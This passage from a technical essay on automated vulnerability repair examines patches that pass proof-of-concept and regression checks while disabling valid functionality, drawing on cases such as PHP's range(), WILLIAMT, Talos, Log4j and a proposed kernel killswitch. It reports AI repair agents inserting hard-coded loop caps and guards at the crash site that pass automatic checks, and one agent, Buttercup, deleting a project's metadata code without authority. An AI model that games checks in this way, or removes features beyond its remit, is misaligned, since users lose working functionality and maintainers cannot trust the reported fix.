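| Float and letter | 5 + 6 | 11 | Numbers | Numbers |
| Integer and digit string | 4 + 7 | 11 | Numbers | Numbers |
| Float and digit string | 5 + 7 | 12 | Characters | Numbers |
| Two letters | 6 + 6 | 12 | Characters | Characters |
| Letter and digit string | 6 + 7 | 13 | Characters | Characters |
| Two digit strings | 7 + 7 | 14 | Characters | Characters |

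Only the fourth row is wrong. A sum of 12 can come from two letters or from a float and a digit, and the comparison treats both cases the same. For `range(9.9, '0')`, the program therefore treated the bits of 9.9 as the memory address of a string, tried to read the first character from that address and crashed.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bug to show how a plausible patch can be wrong. The combination that triggers the bug is a float and a digit string, though the paper describes it as a float and an array. The code marks digit strings with 7, which it borrows from PHP's type code for arrays. Under Banyard's rules, `range()` rejects real arrays with a `TypeError` before it reaches this comparison.

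The developers fixed the bug by changing one line, which now compares each code separately:

```c
/* before */  if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
/* after  */  if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

The code for numbers now handles a float paired with a digit, as it does every other mixture. The developers also added a test that expects `range(9.9, '0')` to return ten floats, from 9.9 down to about 0.9 in steps of 1. The last four contain small rounding errors, as in `3.9000000000000004`, because a computer cannot store most decimal fractions exactly.

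The generated patch adds a check just before the program reads the first characters, which throws an error if any argument isn't a string. It doesn't change the faulty comparison. With the patch, `range(9.9, '0')` stops with an uncaught `ValueError` and the message that the first argument must be a string. The PoC no longer causes a segmentation fault, and PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests still pass.

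Yu and colleagues write that the patch rejects any mixture of types. The arithmetic in the table suggests that it rejects fewer, because the other mixtures go to the code for numbers and never reach the new check. The patch rejects only a float paired with a digit string, in either order. Those are exactly the calls that used to crash, so *N* equals *T*. By the standard of the filter literature, this result is perfect, with no false positives or false negatives. But all of those calls are valid, so none is in *R*, and the patch is a disabling patch.

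The remaining restriction would baffle users. Suppose a website calls `range(12.5, $end)`, where `$end` is a string from a form. The call works if a visitor enters 10, because a two-digit string gets the code for an integer, but the page fails with an error about strings if the visitor enters 9.

The same faulty comparison probably also caused a less visible bug. If the float is in quotes, as in `range('9.9', '0')`, it still gets the code 5, and the sum is again 12. Both arguments are real strings, so the vulnerable program can read their first characters safely, but it would return the characters from 9 down to 0 instead of floats. The generated patch would not change this, since both arguments pass its checks. The developers' line corrects both calls because it fixes the comparison.

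### When the repaired program should accept a crashing input

A crash shows that the program handled an input badly, but not whether the input was valid. Fuzzers produce a great many malformed inputs, so refusing is probably often right, and an agent that always refused would often be correct. The tests that developers wrote after their fixes, some of which Yu and colleagues reproduce, show that it is not always right:

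| Program | Input that used to crash it | Expected result after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | `range(9.9, '0')` | Ten floats |
| Exiv2, which reads image metadata | A 225-byte video file without the metadata | The file's name and size, and a message that it has no such data |
| libxml2, which reads XML | A schema that makes an element a substitute for itself | An error about the circular definition |
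| CPython, the standard Python interpreter | `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` | A `TypeError` |
| HDF5, which stores scientific data | A request for the selected blocks of a data space whose dimensions the caller has removed | A failure code |

The last three inputs specify something that makes no sense, so the program should refuse them. Exiv2 falls somewhere in between, since it reports what it can and indicates what is missing. A compiler can do something similar. In one LLVM bug, a number overflowed while the compiler was calculating which part of memory a function might access. The repaired compiler detects the overflow and stops that calculation, but it doesn't reject the program it is compiling. The calculation had to fail, but a patch that rejected the whole program would disable functionality.

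The program's documentation is the best guide to whether a patch should reject an input. Under PHP's rules for `range()`, the program should accept the call in the first case. In another case from Yu and colleagues, the documentation supports rejecting the input. Python's `ast` module represents source code as a tree of objects, and according to its documentation, each concrete class has a `_fields` attribute. The PoC deletes this attribute and then creates an object, which crashes the interpreter. The old code treated the attribute as optional, and the developers changed the code to raise an error when the attribute is missing.

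When the documentation is unclear, similar inputs can help determine whether an input should be allowed. `range(9.9, 'a')` and `range(12.5, '10')` already worked in the vulnerable version, so it would be odd if `range(9.9, '0')` were forbidden. But even nearly identical inputs can differ in validity, as in the invented example, where the format allows a 512-byte message but not a 513-byte one.

It also matters whether a limit comes from the format or the buffer. In that example, both the format's maximum and the buffer size were 512 bytes. If the format allowed 1,024 bytes, the check `n > 512` would still protect the buffer, but it would reject valid lengths from 513 to 1,024.

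Sometimes the right fix even makes the program accept the inputs that crashed it and reject some that didn't. In `arvo_64898`, another OpenSC bug that Sarker and Lahiri describe, the program requests a random challenge and receives a result code, which is negative if the request failed. The vulnerable program checked for zero instead of a negative code. When the code was zero, it released a file object and then used it, which is a memory error. When the code was negative, it continued despite the failure and didn't crash.

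The developers changed the test to `rv < 0`. When the result is zero, the program now keeps the object and continues, so the inputs that used to crash it work properly. When the result is negative, which indicates a failure, the program releases the object and returns an error, so it refuses inputs that it used to process. A patch that refused only the crashing inputs would have blocked inputs that should work and still accepted inputs that should be refused.

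## Aborting before the flaw is reached

A length check at the top of a function refuses an input before the program has done any work on it. Other patches let the work begin and stop it just before the faulty operation. The same `if` statement can do either job, depending on where it stands, but a late stop can leave work half done. Patches stop the work in four main ways:

- **Early return.** The function returns an error code or a null pointer, and its caller decides what to do. If the caller checks the result, the user sees an error message or a document with something missing. If it doesn't, the program may crash a moment later on the null pointer.
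- **Assertion.** A line such as `assert(len <= 64);` states a condition that should always hold. If it is false, the program prints the file and line number and aborts. The caller never regains control, and the user sees a crash. Release builds often switch assertions off, and in those builds the patch does nothing.
- **Process exit.** `exit(0)` ends the program without a crash and reports success. The user sees it quit, perhaps with unsaved work.
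- **Loop cap.** The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds. The caller usually gets whatever the loop had produced so far, and the user gets a shortened document, often without a warning.

### What counts as a crash

A scoring script that replays a PoC needs a rule for what counts as a crash. The narrowest rule counts only a sanitizer's memory-error report in the output. A wider rule also counts fatal signals, including the one that ends a program when it aborts. Some scripts rely on the fuzzing engine instead. libFuzzer, a common one, runs many inputs in a single process, so it reports an error if the code under test calls `exit`.

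| What the patch does on the PoC | Memory-error report only | Report or fatal signal | libFuzzer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an error that the caller handles | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fails an assertion | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Calls `exit(0)` | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves the loop at a cap | Pass | Pass | Pass |

*AIxCC recap* (lkmidas, 2025) reports that in the AIxCC final, any input that crashed the target counted as a PoV, including inputs that caused libFuzzer timeouts or out-of-memory errors. A patch that made the program fail an assertion on the PoV would therefore probably have scored nothing. An early format, described in Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), required only that the patched program not trigger the competition's own sanitizers and that it keep its expected functionality.

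AIxCC also banned patches that merely avoid detection, for example by moving the vulnerable work into a new process. Functional tests could catch some of the other aborts, but the challenges came with such tests only "in many cases", according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025).

Research systems often check less. Yu and colleagues list 13 that validate patches by running the patched program, and five of these replay only the PoC. A patch that calls `exit(0)` just before the crash can pass that test. Assertions are also a poor substitute for a repair, because in 40 of the 209 vulnerabilities in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the flaw is itself an assertion that an input can make fail.

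Adding tests and fuzzing doesn't catch every abort either. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* compares a repair agent called Kumushi with Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. A patch had to stop the PoC, pass the project's tests and survive 12 hours of fuzzing around the PoC. Reviewers then judged that 57 of the 305 surviving patches treated only a symptom, and 20 of those were guards placed right at the crash.

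One of the guards is in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. A malformed file could give a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, which made the decoding loop run past the end of a buffer. Codex's patch exits the loop when the buffer is full and skips any write beyond it. Kumushi's patch rejects the file with an error about the block size. Neither patch disables anything, since the file is invalid, but Codex's gives the user a damaged recording with no explanation.

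### What an abort leaves behind

An attacker who can overwrite memory may be able to run their own code or change data. If the program aborts before the overwrite, the same input can only cause a denial of service. That is usually a good trade, though less so for a program that many people depend on at once.

An early return keeps the program running, but in whatever state the function left it. In this invented example, a patch adds a length check to a function that appends encrypted records to a file:

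```c
int append(struct store *s, const char *data, size_t len)
{
    char buf[512];
    char *key = make_key(s);           /* allocates memory */
    lock(&s->mutex);
    write_header(s->file, len);        /* announces len bytes */
    if (len > sizeof buf)              /* the patch */
        return ERR_REFUSED;
    memcpy(buf, data, len);
    encrypt(buf, len, key);
    write_data(s->file, buf, len);
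    unlock(&s->mutex);
    free(key);
    return 0;
}
```

The condition is correct if records are limited to 512 bytes, but the check comes too late. On a 600-byte record, the function returns without freeing `key` or releasing the lock, so the next call waits forever. The file is also left with a header for 600 bytes of data that were never written, and a program that reads it may mistake the next record for the missing data. An attacker can still cause a denial of service, because one oversized record blocks all later ones.

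A PoC with a single record would not reveal the stuck lock or the damaged file, although a leak sanitizer might report `key`. Moving the check to the top of the function solves all three problems. Calling `exit` at the patch point would solve the leak and the lock, because the operating system reclaims the memory and a lock private to the process disappears when the process ends, but it would leave the half-written record. Talos, a system that temporarily disables vulnerable functions, returns through the program's existing error-handling code, which is more likely to clean up properly.

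### Iteration limits in AIxCC

When the flaw is an endless loop, the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) causes a timeout, and adding a cap prevents it. Zhang and colleagues found this after the competition, when they ran two other repair agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on its vulnerabilities. MultiRetrieval is a simple agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Both agents used models from around the time of the competition, so newer ones may do better.

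Patches for four of the vulnerabilities often made the mistake of inserting a hard-coded iteration limit. Three of the vulnerabilities were endless loops in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. The fourth, in Apache POI, which reads Office files, was a regular expression that could take extremely long to match. The patches passed the automatic checks, including functional tests, and failed only when experts read them. None of the seven finalists' systems repaired these four either. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the crash report, because a timeout gives little information about where the fault is and repair agents rely heavily on that information.

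The harm from limiting a loop depends on how many rounds a valid document needs. For example, a PDF editor can save changes by appending them to the file, with a table that points back to the previous one. A program that opens the file follows these pointers to the oldest table. If a malicious file contains two tables that point to each other, the program never finishes.

A limit of 1,000 tables would end the loop, but it would also cut off a contract that people had revised and saved 1,500 times, and the program could lose text or whole pages from the early versions. A proper fix records each table's position and stops when a position repeats, which never happens in a valid file.

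Replaying the PoC only shows that a limit is low enough. If each table takes a millisecond to read and the harness allows 25 seconds, the test passes with any limit below about 25,000, including 2. Only a test with a long, valid document can show that the limit is too low. The regular expression is a little different because a slow match eventually finishes. A limit on its steps would reject harmless text that needed more.

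### WILLIAMT's crash-site repair

Some researchers design patches that abort the program on purpose. In *Fixing 7,400 Bugs for 1$*, Zheng, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) distinguish three grades of repair: a controlled crash, a return to the caller with an error, and a fix of the root cause. Their system, WILLIAMT, aims for a controlled crash. They argue that fuzzers find flaws faster than developers can fix them, and that a quick patch at the crash site blocks exploitation while developers look for the cause.

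The cause of a crash can be far from the code that crashes. igraph, a library for analysing networks, read past the end of a table in code that another tool had generated. The developers fixed it by changing one capital letter to lower case in a build option. An agent that saw only the crash report would have had little reason to look there.

WILLIAMT works as follows:

1. It replays the PoC and extracts the type of error and the crashing line from the sanitizer's report, using fixed text patterns.
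2. It shows a language model that line and the two lines on either side. For an overflow, the model only has to name the buffer, its size and the address that the program is about to use.
3. It puts these names into a ready-made check and inserts the check one line above the crash. If the address lies outside the buffer, the program calls `exit(0)`. A second template does the same if the program is about to use memory that it has already released.

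The overflow check tests only one address, so an 8-byte read that starts at the last byte of the buffer still passes. Inserting a line by position can also break the surrounding code. WILLIAMT produced no patch that compiled in about 37% of cases, often for this reason.

Zheng and colleagues tested it on 358 memory errors from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in open-source software, and compared it with CodeRover-S, an agent that looks for the root cause. Both used GPT-4o.

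| | WILLIAMT | CodeRover-S |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Average cost per bug | $0.0026 | $0.93 |
| Average time per bug | Under 1 minute | About 43.5 minutes |

WILLIAMT and CodeRover-S often succeeded on different bugs. Zheng and colleagues report a 73.5% success rate for running WILLIAMT first and then CodeRover-S on the remaining bugs. Their breakdown suggests about 69%, because no tool patched 95 of the bugs and a third tool alone patched another 15.

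Zheng and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if the PoC no longer crashes the program. Their definition doesn't require the patch to pass existing tests, although Yu and colleagues list WILLIAMT among the systems that also run them. Zheng and colleagues examined WILLIAMT's 165 plausible patches more closely by counting how often each patched program reached the crash site when run on the PoC. In 95 cases the count matched the unpatched program's, so the new check stopped the program where it used to crash. In the other 70, the program stopped too soon. They then found by manual review that 39 of the 95 might block valid inputs.

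The remaining 56 patches, covering 16% of the bugs, seem to stop the program only when it is about to make the error. Even these disable functionality if a valid input can trigger the flaw.

Chrome's security guidance, which Zheng and colleagues cite, recommends adding a `CHECK`, a kind of assertion, until a proper fix is ready. A failed `CHECK` crashes the program visibly, whereas `exit(0)` reports success, so a monitor that restarts failed programs might not notice the problem. The `CHECK` is therefore the better stopgap, but a wide crash rule would penalise it.

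The main argument for WILLIAMT is now its price. In the comparison with Kumushi, Codex running on GPT-5.2 produced patches that passed the PoC, tests and fuzzing for 86% of the vulnerabilities, for an average of $0.86 each. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is large. WILLIAMT's price of a fraction of a cent per bug may still appeal to someone with thousands of unfixed flaws and a small budget, provided that a developer reads each patch.

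### Continuing past the error

A program can also keep running after a memory error. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a C compiler that adds checks to memory accesses. If a write falls outside its buffer, the program discards it. If a read does, the program supplies a made-up value and continues.

The made-up values run through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often. A constant value could leave the program in an endless loop. For example, one loop in the file manager Midnight Commander searches past the end of a buffer for a slash, and would never finish if it didn't find one.

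Rinard and colleagues compared this approach with a compiler that ends the program at the first memory error, using five programs with known flaws:

| Program | Ends at the first error | Continues past it |
|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail) | Exits while loading a mailbox with the malicious message | Shows all the mail, with one sender field cut short in the list |
| Mutt (mail) | Exits before its interface appears | Reports that one folder doesn't exist and opens the others |
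| Midnight Commander (files) | Exits on the malicious archive, or at start-up if its settings contain a blank line | Shows a link in the archive as broken |
| Sendmail (mail server) | Exits at start-up because of an unrelated, harmless-looking error | Rejects the malicious address and continues |
| Apache (web server) | Replaces a worker process after each attack | Handles the address correctly |

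Restarting helps Apache, but under attack, the version that kept running instead of restarting served about 5.7 times as many requests. Restarting doesn't help Pine, because the message is still in the mailbox and makes the program exit again. One email therefore keeps the user from reading any of the others. A stopgap that calls `exit` would have the same effect.

A patch that lets the program continue instead of exiting can still disable some functionality. In Mutt, a buffer was too small for certain folder names after conversion to another character encoding. Discarding the extra characters protects memory and, unlike exiting, leaves other folders usable, but the user still can't open a real folder with such a name. A correct fix would allocate a larger buffer.

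The method also hides errors, which reduces the pressure to fix them, although the compiler can log each one. Rinard and colleagues expected it to work best for servers, where a mistake in one request rarely affects the next. They thought it less suitable for numerical programs, where one invented value can affect much of the calculation.

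## When disabling a feature is the intended fix

Developers sometimes switch off a feature on purpose and release the change as their security fix. To show that this is always wrong, one would need four premises:

1. On every benign input, the program should keep doing what it did before the patch.
2. The flaw is separate from the feature, so some patch removes the flaw and keeps the feature.
3. The feature is worth the cost of writing and maintaining that patch.
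4. Somebody can deliver the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

If all four conditions hold, a better patch was available, and a patch that loses functionality is wrong. They hold for PHP's `range()`, where a one-line change made the crashing call work. But each condition fails in some real cases.

### Old behaviour that was wrong

A program can mishandle an input without crashing. In `arvo_64898`, the OpenSC bug with the random challenge, the old program continued after a failed request, and the repaired one returns an error. A tool that compares the two versions detects that an operation used to finish and now stops, but it would detect the same change if a bad patch had broken the operation. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing that a negative result code means failure.

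Sarker and Lahiri describe a second OpenSC patch, `arvo_18798`, which is harder to judge. A loop reads a list of entries, and the first byte of each entry contains its length. In simplified form, the vulnerable code is:

```c
while (len > 1) {
    size_t n = buf[offset] & 0x0F;   /* length of this entry */
    if (n > len) break;
    /* read the entry */
    len -= n + 1;
}
```

If `len` is 3 and the entry's length is also 3, the check accepts the entry and the program computes 3 − 4. An unsigned number can't be negative, so `len` wraps around to a huge value and the loop keeps going. The developers fixed this by changing `n > len` to `n >= len`. They also added a second loop condition, `offset < len`, which changes the program's behavior on some inputs that never caused a crash.

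Sarker and Lahiri treat both changes as intended, but the extra condition may go too far. `len` is the remaining length, so it shrinks as the loop advances. Suppose `offset` grows by the same amount and the list is 12 bytes long, with six two-byte entries. After three entries, `offset` and `len` would both be 6 and the loop would stop, so the developers' own patch would drop half of a valid list that the old program would have read in full.

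A difference between the patched program and the old one can be a correction or a loss of functionality, and the developers' patch doesn't always show which. Deliberate changes in behavior are one reason Sarker and Lahiri's comparison flagged 18% of correct patches.

### Log4j in December 2021

Log4j is a Java library for writing logs. Older versions searched each message for expressions called lookups and replaced them with values, so `${java:version}` became the version of Java. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface that fetches objects by name, sometimes from another machine.

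Programs often log text that strangers supply, such as user names. An attacker could enter a lookup that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would fetch code from it and run it. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, gave this flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Its security page lists what each release changed:

| | Up to 2.14.1 | 2.15.0 | 2.16.0 | 2.17.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups in log messages | On | Off by default | Removed | Removed |
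| Lookups in the configuration | Work | Work | Work | Work |
| JNDI | Any server | Only the same machine, by default | Off by default | Off by default, and never over LDAP |

LDAP is the directory protocol that the best-known attacks used.

Version 2.15.0 kept more of the old functionality and was an incomplete fix. A Log4j configuration can add values that the program stores about the current request, such as the login name, to every line of the log. If an attacker put a JNDI lookup in their login name, Log4j still evaluated it, because it came through the configuration rather than the message. Attackers also had ways around the restriction limiting lookups to the same machine. Apache first scored this second flaw at 3.7, then raised the score to 9.0 when researchers found that it also let attackers run code.

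A week after the first Log4j fix, The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) covered version 2.16.0, which disabled JNDI by default. The Log4j team wrote in the release note, quoted in a ticket from the telecoms software project ONAP, that having JNDI on by default "introduces an undue risk for our users". Anyone who needed JNDI could turn it back on with a setting. Otherwise, the developers told SecurityWeek, JNDI lookups would return a constant value.

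Log4j's message lookups were designed to treat text in a log message as an instruction. If a program logs `"Login failed for " + name`, the library receives a single string, with nothing to mark which part the attacker wrote. Log4j could perhaps have expanded lookups only in the fixed templates that some programs pass separately from the data, but programs that join strings by hand would have remained exposed or lost the feature anyway. Apache had good reason to keep lookups in the configuration, because those come from the people who run the program.

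With message lookups removed, Log4j writes the attacker's text to the log as ordinary text instead of rejecting it. A patch that threw an error on any message containing `${jndi:` would also have stopped the proof-of-concept exploit, but a log has to record whatever happened, including attacks. The threat model on Apache's current *Security* page rules out rejecting user-supplied content because a malicious value could then cause a denial of service.

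Log4j 2.16.0 could fail the usual automatic check, which runs the old test suite. If one of those tests expected `${java:version}` in a message to expand, the release would break it. The developers can delete such a test when they drop the feature, but a repair agent that did the same would appear to be cheating.

### Mitigations and fixes

A mitigation makes a flaw harder or impossible to exploit but leaves it in the program, whereas a fix removes it. Both can reduce functionality, so the amount lost doesn't determine whether a patch is a mitigation or a fix.

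Apache initially recommended a setting that turned off message lookups in older versions of Log4j. It later withdrew the advice because some code ignored the setting, such as calls to `Logger.printf("%s", userInput)`. Users could also delete the `JndiLookup` class from the library's file. This stopped attackers from loading code through JNDI, but Log4j still evaluated other lookups in attackers' text, which could crash the program or reveal private data. Deleting the class was therefore useful in an emergency, but it didn't replace upgrading.

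Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835 (OS Builds 26200.6899 and 26100.6899)* (2025) describes a Windows update that removes a modem driver, `ltmdm64.sys`. A driver is software that lets an operating system use a device, so fax modems that depend on this one no longer work. Another company, Agere, made the driver, but it shipped with Windows, and NVD's *CVE-2025-24990* (2025) records that it contained vulnerabilities. Removing the driver fixes them because it removes the vulnerable code.

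A bounds check or similar repair might well have saved the fax modem driver. Microsoft did not explain in its notice why it didn't attempt one, but few people still use fax modems, and someone would have had to maintain another company's old code for them. This suggests that not every feature is worth maintaining, although removing one still hurts an office that relies on it.

The update also stops File Explorer from previewing files downloaded from the internet. Microsoft (2025) explains that a file could contain HTML tags that point to an outside address, and that previewing it could leak the user's NTLM hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can abuse. The mitigation affects only files that Windows has marked as coming from the internet, and a user who trusts a file can unblock it in its properties or open it. When a preview is blocked, the preview pane displays a warning.

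Unblocking may not always restore a disabled feature. TinnyTiny (2025) reports in *How to bypass*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, following the instructions, logging in again and restarting without getting previews back. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test unblocking as well as the block.

### Disabling functions until a patch is ready

Even if a perfect patch is possible, users may have to wait for it. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) examined 131 vulnerabilities in five popular programs and found an average delay of 52 days between disclosure and patch. A third of the patches took more than 30 days.

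Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing a setting, but Huang and colleagues found such a workaround for only 25.2% of the vulnerabilities they checked. These settings often disabled more than necessary. For a flaw in how the web server lighttpd decoded one kind of password, the published workaround turned off every kind of login.

Their system, Talos, disables only the function that contains the flaw. It doesn't need a PoC, just the function's name. The difficulty is choosing what the function should return, since a wrong value could crash the caller or make it believe that a check had succeeded. Talos therefore looks for a value that the program already uses to report failure:

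- **Logged errors.** The developer tells Talos which functions write error messages, usually between one and four per program. If a branch calls one of them and then returns a constant, Talos uses that constant.
- **Null pointers.** If a function returns a pointer and at least one caller checks whether it is `NULL`, Talos returns `NULL`.
- **Passed-on errors.** Functions often return the error code of a function they called, or translate it into their own. Talos follows these links in both directions to find more error values.
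- **Callers.** If a function has no error value but all its callers do, Talos disables the callers.

Talos then inserts a `return` as the function's first statement, as in this invented example:

```c
int load_font(struct doc *d, const char *name)
{
    return ERR_FONT;              /* added by Talos */

    if (name == NULL) {
        log_error("no font name");
        return ERR_FONT;          /* where it found the value */
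    }
    /* vulnerable code */
}
```

None of the function's work begins, so it can't leave behind a locked file or a half-written record.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 11 real vulnerabilities and blocked the exploit every time. The cost varied enormously:

| Program | Flaw | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| lighttpd | Memory error in password decoding | Basic logins; other kinds still worked |
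| lighttpd | Endless loop on a crafted header | Every request |
| lighttpd | Database commands in a host name | Every request that named a host |
| Apache web server | Data leak from the status page | The status page |
| Squid (web proxy) | Overflow in the HTTP version number | Every request |
| Squid | Crash on a request for part of a file | Partial downloads; clients got the whole file |
| SQLite (database) | Memory error in sorting rules | Custom sorting rules, which now crashed it |
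| SQLite | Memory error in a tracing command | All the special commands for settings |
| ProFTPD (file server) | Backdoor in the help command | Help |
| ProFTPD | Directory commands without a login | Those commands |
| ProFTPD | Copy commands without a login | Those commands |

The Talos paper counts eight of the eleven cases as causing little or no loss of functionality. In the other three, the server refused all or most requests, so an administrator might as well have switched it off. SQLite crashed because Talos wrongly made a function return `NULL`, which the function never normally does and its caller didn't check for. A proper fix for the ProFTPD backdoor would delete the attacker's code and keep the help command.

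Huang and colleagues estimated that Talos could handle 53.5% of future flaws, about twice the share of flaws that had a workaround in the settings. They found that Talos could disable 75.1% of functions. When they disabled 320 functions one at a time and ran tests, the program's main features still worked in 71.3% of cases. The estimate is the product of these two percentages. It assumes that flaws are spread evenly over a program's functions, and it counts a patch as a success even if it breaks minor features.

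Linux kernel developers considered a similar idea in 2026. Help Net Security's *Linux developers weigh emergency “killswitch” for vulnerable kernel functions* (2026) reports that researchers prompted the proposal by publishing a working exploit for Copy Fail, a flaw that gives ordinary users full control of a machine, while several Linux distributions were still preparing their patched versions. Levin, in *[PATCH v3] killswitch*, proposed a command that makes a chosen kernel function return a fixed value without running. The change takes effect at once and lasts until the administrator cancels it or restarts the machine. Using the command against Copy Fail stops programs from sending data to the kernel's encryption service through one particular interface. The proposal was still under review in May 2026.

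Unlike Talos, the killswitch lets the administrator choose the return value and doesn't check it. Levin's guide shows how this can go wrong. One function in the affected code counts the memory entries that an operation needs. If an administrator makes it return zero, its caller reserves space for one entry but copies in all the entries, writing past the end of that space, which would make the mitigation worse than the original bug. Levin therefore advises disabling the highest-level function that leads to the flaw, where the caller already expects that the operation might fail.

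Reviewers also worried about functions that enforce security. In *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list, Levin (2026) quotes the objection that an administrator could switch off permission checks by making them always return zero, which means success.

In the days before a fix arrives, the choice is between losing a feature and staying exposed. Disabling a rarely used feature can be the right mitigation even if everyone agrees that the feature should come back.

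### What makes the decision legitimate

You can't tell these cases from bad patches by the code alone, since Talos inserts an early `return` and so does Kali, the tool that repairs programs by deletion. The circumstances matter more, especially who decided to disable the feature. The Log4j team and Microsoft decide what their products are for, and administrators decide which features their own machines don't need. When they drop a feature, the inputs that relied on it are no longer in *H*, the set of inputs the program should handle. Buttercup, the agent that deleted the metadata code from nDPI, had no authority to decide that users no longer needed that code.

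The people who lose the feature also need to know that it was disabled. Apache and Microsoft described the losses in their release notes. The killswitch writes a line to the system log each time someone uses it and marks the kernel as modified, so a developer later investigating a crash knows a function was disabled. Without such a notice, users see only a bug and may spend days looking for its cause.

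Fixes are usually better when they are narrow and reversible, but there are exceptions. Log4j 2.15.0 was narrower and easier to undo than 2.16.0, but it left users exposed. A switch that turns the feature back on can also restore the flaw. Apache advised against re-enabling JNDI in 2.16.0 because that version still allowed connections over LDAP.

It also helps if users have another way to do the same thing. Someone who wanted the Java version in every log line could put the lookup in the configuration, and someone who wants to see a trusted download can open it. Owners of the fax modems, however, have to buy different hardware.

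Authority and disclosure seem necessary for a removal to be legitimate, while the other criteria determine how good the decision is. Microsoft permanently removed the modem driver and left its users without a substitute, but it had the right to do so and openly disclosed the removal. A repair agent's deletion could be narrow and easy to reverse but still illegitimate if the agent presented it as a complete repair. An agent that thinks a feature should go can propose removing it, explain what would be lost and leave the decision to the maintainers.

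An automatic scorer sees these criteria unevenly:

| Criterion | What a script can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the task allows the feature to go | Whether the maintainers would agree, if the task doesn't say |
| Disclosure | Whether the patch's description mentions the loss | Whether it mentions every loss |
| Narrowness | Which of the tested inputs now behave differently | Untested inputs, and how much each one matters |
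| Reversibility | Whether the tests pass again with the feature switched back on, and whether the PoC works again too | Whether users will find the switch |
| Substitute | Whether a named alternative gives the same result | Whether users can realistically change over |

The script has the least information for checking authority, the most important criterion, unless the task designers supply the answer. They could list the features that a patch may remove and change the tests to match. For a task based on Log4j 2.16.0, they would have to state that a patch may remove lookups in messages but must keep lookups in the configuration. Otherwise, an agent that made the same decision as Apache could fail the old tests.

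## What a regression suite must do to catch a disabling patch

If nobody has decided that a feature may go, the project's existing tests are often the only automatic protection it has. They protect it only if at least one test fails when the feature is lost. For a test to fail because of a patch, three conditions must hold:

1. The test runs the changed code with an affected input, which is a benign input that the patched program no longer handles.
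2. The patched program behaves differently on this run, for example in its output or in a file that it writes.
3. An assertion looks at the difference. In a test, an assertion is a line that compares a result with the expected one.

Suppose a patch makes the record parser reject every record over 64 bytes, and the program skips rejected records. Suppose also that a later image in a document replaces an earlier one.

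| Test | Affected input? | Result differs? | Assertion looks at it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse a 30-byte title and compare it | No | No | No | Pass |
| Parse a 5,000-byte image and a 50-byte replacement, then compare the final image | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| Parse a 5,000-byte image and check that the program exits normally | Yes | Yes | No | Pass |
| Parse a 5,000-byte image and compare it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail |

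All four tests run the new length check, but only the last one fails.

Real suites have let patches through in similar ways. The exit-code scripts for libtiff failed to meet the third condition, and so did the Java test whose assertion never ran after jKali deleted code.

*Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, sets similar requirements for the tests it takes from developers' fixes. Each test must run the code paths the fix changes, and its assertions must check the security-relevant behaviour, not just that a new feature works. The benchmark's creators check this by hand, because a fix can change a test file only to rename something.

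### What line coverage can show

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is easy to measure but establishes only part of the first condition. It can show that a test ran the changed code, but not that the test did so with an affected input.

The parser's patch is a single line, `if (len > 64) return ERR_REFUSED;`. The test with the 30-byte title runs that line, so a line coverage tool reports the whole patch as covered, even though the `return` never executes. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is true. A 200-byte label would meet that requirement, but the parser is right to refuse that label. The tests can therefore reach full line and branch coverage of the patch without including a large image, which the parser should accept.

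When a patch deletes code, test coverage can differ depending on whether it is measured before or after the patch. If the tests run 800 of a program's 1,000 lines, coverage is 80%. Deleting an untested 50-line feature raises it to 84%, because the tests now run 800 of 950 lines.

Coverage of the unpatched program is more useful. If no test runs the lines that a patch deletes, the deletion is very unlikely to make a test fail. If a test runs them and passes, its input is probably benign, but the test may not check what those lines do. Coverage is therefore stronger evidence that a suite can't catch a patch than that it can.

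### A simple probability model

Suppose a suite has *n* tests and each one independently meets all three conditions with probability *p*. Each test misses the patch with probability 1 − *p*, so the whole suite misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The probability *p* is the product of three numbers. For example, if 2% of the tests run the changed code with an affected input, the result differs in 90% of those, and half of the tests with a different result have an assertion that checks it, then *p* is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.009. A suite of 100 tests would then miss the patch about 40% of the time.

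The table gives the chance of a miss for other values:

| *p* | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance that the suite misses a disabling patch depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of tests that catch it. The suite misses it about 37% of the time when that number is 1 and about 5% when it is 3.

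In this model, large suites should rarely miss a disabling patch. A suite of roughly 18,700 tests, the size of PHP's, is more likely than not to miss one only if *p* is below about 1 in 27,000. Yet PHP's suite missed the patch that broke `range(9.9, '0')`.

### Why thousands of tests can miss one path

The model is too optimistic because real tests aren't independent. Developers write them in groups, usually for features that they are working on or that have caused trouble before.

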